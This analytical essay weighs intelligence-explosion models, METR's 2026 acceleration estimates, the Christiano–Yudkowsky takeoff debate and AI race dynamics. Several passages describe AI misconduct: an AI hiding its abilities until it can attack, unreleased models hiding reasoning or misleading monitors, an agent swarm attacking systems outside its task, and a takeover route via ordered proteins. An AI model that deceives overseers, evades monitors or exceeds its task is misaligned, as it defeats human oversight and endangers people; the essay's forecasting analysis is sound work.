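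For k above 1 the model eventually breaks down. At k = 1.5 the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, and capability becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. They expect some limit to flatten the curve first. He argues that the most important limit is the time each loop takes. If training each successor takes at least three months, at most four steps fit into a year, and their total stays finite even if each step is larger than the last.

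Ord also shows that the formula leaves out some possibilities. If growth is proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A, capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. An explosion therefore doesn't require a singularity, and disproving the singularity wouldn't remove the risk.

A more awkward problem is that A has no natural unit. Suppose capability grows exponentially when researchers measure it as work done per chip. If they measure it as the logarithm of that quantity instead, the same progress is linear, and k drops from 1 to 0 although the AI has not changed. Many recent models avoid this problem by using A for computational efficiency, but Ord says they then describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He treats the labour explosion as something like a lower bound, since AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

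### Arguments about the exponent

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what evidence could settle the size of the returns, and illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's output grows when each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. (Yudkowsky also calls this average k, but it is not the exponent above.) In Fermi's reactor the average reached 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could stop the reactor in time because he understood neutrons, and Yudkowsky worried that nobody understands thinking nearly as well.

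He sketched three outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one. In a "combustion", which he took to be roughly Hanson's view, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows exponentially. In an "explosion", an AI uses its gains to improve its own design so quickly that it far surpasses everyone else.

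Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion mostly by appealing to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to find. He added that an AI could reinvest its gains in its own intelligence, which humans have never been able to do. Farming, science and computers made people richer, but nobody could use that wealth to get faster neurons.

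He admitted that this account of the fossils was greatly oversimplified. Even a careful version would cover only the range from ape to human, and it would measure difficulty in evolutionary time, which may have little to do with how hard the next step is for engineers. It is decent evidence that returns don't fall steeply before the human level, but weak evidence about what happens beyond it.

The philosopher David Thorstad draws the opposite conclusion from the history of technology. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate is extraordinary and needs far more evidence than its defenders have given. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, and that a process can speed up only as far as its slowest part allows. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to improvements in computing, because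 in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Chess ratings are logarithmic, which weakens the chess example. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad. Forecasts have gained about one useful day per decade while computers became vastly more powerful, and forecast range is measured in days, which is a linear scale.

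His point about ideas getting harder to find rests partly on work by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This doesn't prove a slowdown, because an 18-fold increase in effort is only about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same period. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, with no need for factories, progress would have kept accelerating.

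Ord's derivation explains how both things can be true. He starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ their individual productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so k is below 1 and Thorstad is right. If AIs do all the research, however, the workforce is the available computing power C multiplied by the AIs' efficiency A. Substituting CA for L gives

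k = 1 + λ − β

The runaway can now continue even as ideas get harder to find, as long as λ is larger than β. Economists usually report the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when k is above 1.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the most detailed estimates of this ratio for software, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and concludes that returns may be high enough for a runaway but that the evidence is inconclusive. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for the ratio and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.5, k is 1.08, with a range from 0.25 to 1.36. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take four years at the top of the range and about 260 years at the bottom. Someone who already expects either a fizzle or an explosion can read these estimates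 without changing their mind.

### What current measurements say about k

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two reactions to AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Measuring k would help decide between these views, but it requires a good measure of A, data on the pace of progress at several levels of A, and some assurance that nothing else changed in the meantime.

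The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They compared how fast Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks grew before and after October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores grew 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

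If k is above 1, growth speeds up as AI improves. It can also speed up when k is 0.5, if computing power keeps growing. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that k is 0.5. While humans do the research, capability in Jones's model grows steadily at half the rate at which the research staff grows. When AIs take over, each improvement also enlarges the workforce, and capability settles at a new steady growth rate equal to that of computing power. If computing power now grows as fast as the staff used to, the pace of progress has exactly doubled and will not rise again. METR's result therefore shows that the feedback loop exists and is already strong, but it does not show that progress will keep accelerating. A second doubling of the pace, without faster growth in computing power, would be much better evidence of that.

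Even if k is above 1, the result doesn't determine its size. In the simple model, the relative growth rate is proportional to A^(k−1), where A is research capability. If the growth rate doubled, k is about 1.3 if research capability rose tenfold over the same period, but only about 1.1 if it rose a thousandfold. Nobody knows how many points on a benchmark index correspond to a doubling of research capability.

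The acceleration could also be partly a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before. An earlier case makes this plausible, since Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up around the time developers began training models to reason at length, which was a new method and not a sign of AI improving itself. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that although the public models could look like a single jump, Anthropic's unreleased models make it clear that progress has continued at the faster rate.

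Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding bears most closely on k, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. How much the finding changes someone's view will depend on how much they trust METR.

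*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so for the total to double, better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra, who now works at METR but not on this assessment, raises the estimate to about ten times because easy ideas also run out faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Self-reports deserve some suspicion, since METR found in 2025 that programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

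Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started instead from reported code output and reached a lower figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then under a standard economic model the researcher's total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. Because experiments also need computing power, the gain in overall progress is smaller, at about 1.8. Kwa accepts that AI may write wordier or less useful code, which would lower the figures further. In both calculations, much of the gain in labour does not carry through to progress, which keeps λ down.

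In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. This loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

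Inferring a large k from this bend would be a mistake. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a poor stand-in for A because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The broader capability indices also don't show the bend. METR researchers have hypothesised that loss and capability diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

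The bend may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using ideas that its human researchers had collected in the meantime. That would produce the same bend without any feedback from AI. The loss figures are good evidence that pretraining hadn't run out of improvements by 2026, which counts against a very steep fall in returns, but they don't show whether humans or AI made the improvements.

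These measurements make a fizzle at today's level of ability hard to believe. They don't settle whether k is 0.8 or 1.3, so a person's estimate of k still depends mostly on their prior about returns.

### From intelligence to power

If AI research did run away, it would produce an AI that is very good at thinking, but people would still own the factories. The worried forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study expected the AI to prevail over humans anyway, because more intelligent species have often displaced less intelligent ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem, since the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Humans had no claws or armour, yet they wiped out many animals stronger than themselves. If they did so because they were more intelligent, then greater intelligence can be enough to overcome a physical disadvantage.

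The problem with this argument is that humans had roughly modern brains long before they had much power. For most of the past 300,000 years, they lived in small, scattered groups. Neanderthals had brains as large as theirs and still disappeared. An animal can also displace others without being cleverer. The brown tree snake, for example, reached Guam around the Second World War and destroyed most of the island's native forest birds.

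In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument on this gap between intelligence and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that humans owe theirs mostly to technology. A modern engineer is far more powerful than a Stone Age hunter with the same brain. People who use AI will become more powerful too, they argue, so AI won't necessarily outstrip them. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at predicting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, partly because more intelligence can't remove some of the uncertainty in such tasks. They advise worrying less about how capable AI becomes and more about what people allow it to control.

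The Spanish conquest of Mexico gives some support to the view that power depends on more than intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred men, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. The Spaniards had steel, horses, tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox on their side, but they weren't more intelligent than the Aztecs.

But the technology that gives an engineer an advantage over a hunter is the stored thinking of millions of people over thousands of years, and an AI may not have to wait that long. A million copies of an AI that each worked ten times as fast as a person would do ten million person-years of thinking in one year, and they could immediately share what they learned. This reply also strengthens the species argument somewhat. If human power came from accumulating ideas, then the speed of accumulation matters most, and an AI would have a larger advantage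 there than in raw cleverness. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice also assumes that people can tell when an AI is gaining power and will want to stop it, but people could willingly give power to an AI that is useful enough.

A more practical objection is that thinking is only part of the work. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials, factories and paperwork took nearly all the time in between, so an infinitely intelligent designer would have saved less than a week. In general, if thinking takes a share s of a project's time and nothing else changes, perfect intelligence makes the project at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. The limit is twice as fast when thinking takes half the time, and ten times as fast when it takes nine tenths.

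The weak point in that formula is the assumption that nothing else changes, because a more intelligent planner will look for a way around the slow step. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario for an intelligence explosion relied on such a workaround. His AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular factories. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures and saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work, so intelligence can remove a bottleneck. But molecular factories did not follow, because other bottlenecks remained. This is weak evidence against a chain of such steps happening in days.

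Institutional delays protect people from an AI only if the AI has to respect them. A drug company can't sell a vaccine without trials, but someone who wants to release a pathogen doesn't need a licence. Delays from materials and experiments would slow an attack too, because an AI would still need equipment, supplies and tests of its design, and it would have to hide them all. Forecasters who picture AI mainly as a maker of products may therefore overrate regulation as a safeguard, while those who picture it mainly as a strategist may underrate how often physical problems make plans fail.

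Bottlenecks mostly provide time. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI with bad aims a 60% chance of taking over if it can act within weeks, and a 10% chance if it needs ten years of visible construction and testing. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her overall estimate is 35%. If she becomes 90% sure of the slow case, her estimate falls to 15%, even though her views on the AI's intelligence and aims have not changed.

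## Whether competition makes AI progress gradual and safe

People who trust markets often expect humanity to get that extra time and companies to use it well. The first expectation rests on the belief that companies seeking profit sell each useful system as soon as they can build it, so weak AI is in use years before strong AI. The second rests on the belief that companies whose products do harm lose customers, face penalties in court and damage their reputations. Either belief lowers a person's p(doom), but someone can hold one without the other, since competition could make progress both gradual and reckless.

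### Christiano's investment argument

Christiano argued for the first belief in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay. The argument goes roughly like this.

1. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the full version.
2. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be worth a great deal of money.
3. Investors can see this, so they pay for the worse version first, and firms compete to build it.
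4. By the time anyone can build an AI that could take over the world, a huge industry has spent years selling weaker ones and has already made the easy improvements.
5. Enormous impact therefore comes some years after merely large impact.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, including a passage that puts the argument in dollar terms. If someone can raise X dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. If X is $100 billion, the earlier project costs $50 billion and pays for itself within the six months if the AI earns a little over $8 billion a month. The same reasoning applies to each earlier six-month period, back to products already on sale.

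Yudkowsky rejected the second step. He argued that having 95% of a technology rarely brings even 10% of its impact. No earlier company, he said, had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. He added that even if someone did earn six months of profits first, everyone would still die. This second point limits how much the investment argument can lower a risk estimate, because early profits give people a warning but someone still has to act on it.

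Christiano also made a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, though most people would consider it very fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at the present rate of about 3%, doubling takes roughly 25 years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

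The historical record mostly supports his view. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two probable cases, both before 3000 BC, when the figures are largely guesswork. The Industrial Revolution was not close to being one.

A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* helps show what the test measures. Suppose AI can do anything people do, so that its output simply adds to theirs, and that AI output triples every year. The table sets human output at 100 and ignores its ordinary growth.

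| Years until the first one-year doubling begins | AI output | Growth in total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 20% |
| 1 | 33 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 100% |

Over the first four years the total rises from 101 to 200, and ordinary human growth pushes that past a doubling, so Christiano's prediction comes true. If AI output instead quadruples every year and human output grows by 3%, the total rises by only about two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and his prediction fails. Both paths are smooth. The prediction fails once AI output grows more than about 3.2 times a year, so it tests how fast AI output grows and is a poor guide to whether it jumps. Even when the prediction holds, AI is adding only two or three percentage points to growth four years before the economy doubles in a single year, so GDP would give a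 late warning.

### Late markets and blocked products

The argument depends on investors foreseeing profits, and Yudkowsky doubted that they do this well enough. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked again on 20 September 2021, markets were falling over Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer whose troubles Yudkowsky had read about several weeks before. He said that traders should also have reacted earlier to Covid and to the American mortgage market. Anyone can sell a share in seconds, but very few people can start a chip maker or an AI laboratory. Yudkowsky asked why wise investment should force the impact of AI to come early and smoothly if even share prices move late and wildly.

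Christiano replied that the market had dropped 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. He left readers to interpret these figures, but more of the fall came during the drift than during the panic, which is close to the early reaction Yudkowsky thought was missing. Yudkowsky answered that a 2% move was near noise and that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

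Evergrande is a poor example anyway, because an efficient price should jump when news arrives. If it were going to slide predictably, traders could profit by selling at the start. The more serious charge is that markets react late, and Covid is much better evidence for that. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but American shares reached a record high on 19 February before losing a third of their value in under five weeks.

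But a market that reacts three weeks late can still finance a four-year boom. The mortgage crisis is a bigger problem for Christiano's view, because lenders and investors overlooked that danger for years. An error that long could last through the whole period in which weaker AI was supposed to transform the economy.

Investors may also foresee a profitable system but be unable to sell what it makes. Yudkowsky thought that law and bureaucracy block most uses of a moderately clever AI. Better house designs don't help where building houses is illegal, and a car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is almost worthless unless somebody builds a fenced-off city for it. He compared Bitcoin with e-gold, an earlier digital currency that got into trouble with regulators. Making e-gold 10% better would have earned nothing because it was already illegal, so the reward went to Bitcoin, which was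 different enough to escape the rules. On this view, partial systems barely affect GDP, and the first AI to visibly affect the world is one that doesn't need permission. His central forecast was that growth stays at around 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies.

Christiano answered with a list of things that regulators mostly allow: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some countries might refuse to build them, but it would be odd if the whole world did. Cotra added chip design and shipping logistics, which ordinary customers don't see. Both thought houses and hospitals were the wrong industries to watch.

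Yudkowsky partly conceded the point, saying that if AI sped up every stage of chip manufacturing and the production of computing power quadrupled from 2.5% of world output, it would feel to him like part of an intelligence explosion. Christiano had the stronger argument here, because one lightly regulated industry is enough to attract the investment. But the same example weakens his output test. Production of computing power could quadruple while world output rose by less than a tenth, so a takeoff concentrated in data centres could be well advanced before the economy doubled in four years or in one.

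Another objection, which doesn't depend on investors or regulators, is that an AI might hide its abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI that wants to destroy humanity, has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and expects to need 800 to build a suitable weapon. Its best plan is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year. Nobody can pay for an ability that the AI hides, so growth looks disappointing until the attack. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it does has good reason to do nothing wrong, but that this reason disappears once it is certain of hiding everything, so a small improvement in ability can completely change its behaviour. This is the best argument on his side, but it works only if the AI already has bad aims, so a forecaster who thinks misalignment is improbable can accept it and still expect a gradual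 takeoff.

### Innovation and industry

Yudkowsky wondered whether advanced AI would be more like a single innovation or like a performance measure for a whole industry. Christiano agreed that this was where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought an innovation starts small, with little effect, and by the time it matters a great deal it has become an industry in which many well-funded firms make steady improvements. He thought deep learning was already developing this way.

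They tested the idea on the board game Go. Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is a unit of head start for the weaker player). He first estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, was about five years ahead of that trend. After rechecking DeepMind's ratings, he raised the estimate to between seven and nine years, and then to ten. He acknowledged that this was a large jump, but said it happened because hardly anyone had spent money on computer Go before DeepMind, so its budget produced a lot of progress at once. He didn't expect this to happen in a field where every large company was already spending what it could.

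Yudkowsky thought the decisive idea might come from a neglected part of a well-funded field, where one company could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million. He cited the Wright brothers' aircraft and the atomic bomb as precedents. Christiano replied that the first aircraft had to get much better before they mattered. He considered the bomb the most extreme case that was plausible, and noted that it took years of work and tens of billions of dollars from a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

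Jumps happen in technology, but not often. Katja Grace and her colleagues picked 38 technological trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and found ten large, clear ones. Many of these were in measures of performance that few people were paying for, such as how high a gun could fire a shell. This fits Christiano's explanation rather well.

The weakness in Christiano's position, which he accepted, is that an industry can speed up without needing a neglected idea if its product does its research. In the most extreme takeoff he found plausible, AI's abilities double once a year while humans do the research, then in six months, three months and so on once AI takes over the research. All the remaining doublings would fit into one year, so progress would be continuous but too fast to call gradual. This could happen only if earlier systems had had no physical effect on the economy, which he thought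 unlikely.

### Short timelines and an underinvesting industry

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responded to the debate by pointing out that a gradual takeoff is hard to combine with an early one. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, then on Christiano's view the economy should double in 2029, after already doubling between 2025 and 2028. Growth should probably also have been speeding up when Kokotajlo wrote, but it wasn't.

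He made the same point about investment. If 2021's methods, with less than ten million times the computing power, were enough for something extraordinarily powerful, then companies were close to the most valuable product in history and spending very little on it. In that case the AI industry was not an efficient market, and nobody should rely on its efficiency to make progress gradual.

People can fully accept this argument and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Kokotajlo said that Cotra and Christiano mostly responded by doubting that AI would arrive within ten years, while he mostly doubted that the takeoff would be gradual. An invented example shows how strongly the conclusion depends on prior beliefs. Two forecasters both give a gradual takeoff a 70% chance. Ines gives early arrival a 20% chance and Karl gives it 80%, and both treat the two questions as independent. Both then accept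 that an early arrival and a gradual takeoff can't occur together, so they rule out that combination and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, before | 20% | 80% |
| Gradual takeoff, before | 70% | 70% |
| Early arrival, after | 7% | 55% |
| Gradual takeoff, after | 65% | 32% |

Ines and Karl started with the same confidence in markets and accepted the same argument, but Karl ended up half as confident as Ines that takeoff would be gradual. The example treats the conflict as absolute. The real conflict is weaker, but it would push them in the same directions.

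An industry can also underinvest when its companies are acting sensibly. A company that expects human-level AI in two years, and buys enough computing power to match, may go bankrupt if the revenue arrives in three. It also can't be sure of keeping the profits, because rivals will copy what works. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, the interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether his company was underinvesting in computing power given how soon he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center". This is Kokotajlo's argument applied to a single firm. If the people who expect human-level AI soonest have sound business reasons to hold back, then spending will lag behind what the technology could do, and more of its impact will come late and all at once.

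### What had happened by late 2026

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected this spending to reach trillions. When Yudkowsky asked what he meant by things getting crazy, Christiano gave the example of Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky said investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" under his model.

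Christiano was much closer on spending. Early in 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, told investors to expect about $650 billion of capital spending between them that year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, so the total doesn't directly measure spending on AI research. Christiano had also said that a leap from $100 billion of research spending in all of history to a trillion in one year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. The expected rise of about 60% in a year is fast, but far smaller than that.

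His other forecasts about competition did less well. He expected rivals to erode the profit margin on Nvidia's chips, which he put at ten times cost, and said Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. By the end of 2025 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world and far ahead of TSMC, the comparison he proposed. He also guessed that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, would start at less than $10 million a year in value and then roughly double annually, which gives at most $160 million after four years. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code, a later rival, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, about six months after its general release. These misses suggest that one firm can keep a large lead for years and that income from AI can rise much more steeply than a believer in smooth growth expected, though neither shows that AI itself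 improved suddenly.

The larger economy has hardly changed. Christiano thought that by the time AI took over AI research, making computers and software would account for 10–20% of world output. The four companies' planned spending is a little over 0.5% of world output, and even if it doubled every year it would still be below 10% after four years. Meanwhile, METR's measurements suggest that AI has already sped up AI research considerably, while world output still grows at about 3% a year. This looks like the extreme case that Christiano considered unlikely, in which AI transforms AI research first and the physical economy later. Kokotajlo described roughly the same tension, and anyone who now expects human-level AI within two or three years has to resolve it.

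Another problem for the investment argument is that companies no longer sell their best systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

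Yudkowsky predicted something like this in 2021, when he wrote that prototypes would be much more advanced than anything companies could sell. He expected regulation and slow commercialisation to cause the gap, whereas Mills's sources blamed the models' behaviour. Christiano can reply that he always expected companies to use AI mainly to improve hardware and software, and that investors clearly are paying for work inside the laboratories. That defends the prediction of early investment but not of early warning, because if the strongest models work only on building their successors, customers and governments learn about AI from systems that are already out of date. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it, so even the developers may know less about their models than they think.

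A forecaster who expected competition to make progress gradual should therefore judge two parts of that belief separately. The part about money has held up well, but the claim that the public would see each stage before the next one arrives has become much weaker.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

Much ordinary experience supports the second belief, that markets push firms towards safe AI. Airlines are extremely safe, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. But this pressure works best when accidents are visible, people can tell who caused them, and the customers and courts are still there afterwards. Boeing rushed out its 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The company lost more than $20 billion and had to fix the plane, but only after those people had died.

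An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and extinction is about the largest one possible. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion can take a shortcut that brings in $5 billion but adds a 0.1% chance of human extinction. Its owners can lose at most the firm, so their expected cost is $1 billion and the shortcut looks profitable. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, less than a tenth of what American government agencies normally assume, the expected cost to everyone is $8 trillion, about 8,000 times the cost to the owners.

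The managers would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a 0.1% chance of death is about what American loggers face in a year, and people take that job for an ordinary wage.

Lawsuits after a disaster can't close the gap, because nobody could collect damages after an extinction, and even a smaller disaster could bankrupt the firm before it had paid for most of the damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in 2024 that courts should instead award extra damages in minor AI accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that firms pay for the risk while they still can. This might work reasonably well if disasters come with many near misses, and badly if a dangerous AI causes no accidents until it is able to cause a disaster. Confidence in liability therefore depends on the belief, from the first half of the argument,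 that there will be early warnings.

### A model of a race

Externalities would make even a single firm careless. Competition can add to the danger, even if every firm takes full account of its own destruction. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race between n teams. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise destroys everything. A team values its own safe victory at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is how much it minds losing.

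Suppose nobody knows any team's capability when choosing. If a team cuts its care by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, because the winning AI is safe with probability s whoever builds it. On the other hand, in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added d to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, which gives

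s = μ/(ne)

or full care, if the formula comes to more than 1.

If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two firms take full care and there is no disaster. With four firms, each takes half as much care, so the chance of disaster is 50%, although all four would be better off if they all took full care. If the four firms minded losing only half as much, they would take full care again. They would also do so if μ were 2, because differences in skill would then matter more than anything a firm could gain from a shortcut.

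The model is crude because it assumes one race with one winner and firms that all understand the danger perfectly, whereas real firms disagree about it. Its most doubtful assumption is that care always slows a firm down. Customers want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so some safety work earns back its cost. Someone who thinks most safety work does this will find the race much less frightening. But the work that matters most for preventing catastrophe, such as holding back a finished AI for months of testing, probably does slow a firm down.

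### The race to the top and the calls for pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the most developed case that competition can reward care. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

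This is plausible, though it is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and the mechanism works only for practices that job candidates can see and admire. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He also sees a tension in his approach, since a leading company has more influence over its rivals but speeds everyone up. The employees who spoke to Mills were less confident than he is, and feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic told her that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

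By September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei no longer thought that example and reputation were enough. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was helping to build its successors much faster than before, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits on the pace of AI agreed between democratic governments and companies, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and he noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support.

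His November essay outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. It also announced that Anthropic, acting alone, would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, points out that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

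The company will wait 14 days while its rivals are free to carry on, but its head would accept 60 to 90 days if the rule bound everybody. On those figures, competition shortens the waiting period by about four fifths. Investors don't seem to have minded the 14-day wait. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which might mean that investors value caution, or only that they expect the wait to cost the company little.

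Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture" when it calls for regulation. The term describes an industry shaping regulation to its own advantage, typically by backing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. The November plan gives some grounds for the suspicion, because audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more, and a shared slowdown would protect firms that are already ahead. The waiting period fits the accusation less well, because it would most restrict whichever company has the most advanced model.

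The plan is weak evidence about Amodei's motives. A frightened executive and a calculating one might both ask for audits and speed limits, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and people keep whatever opinion of regulated industries they started with. The voluntary steps are slightly better evidence of sincere concern, because a company that only wanted to burden its rivals had no need to take those steps first.

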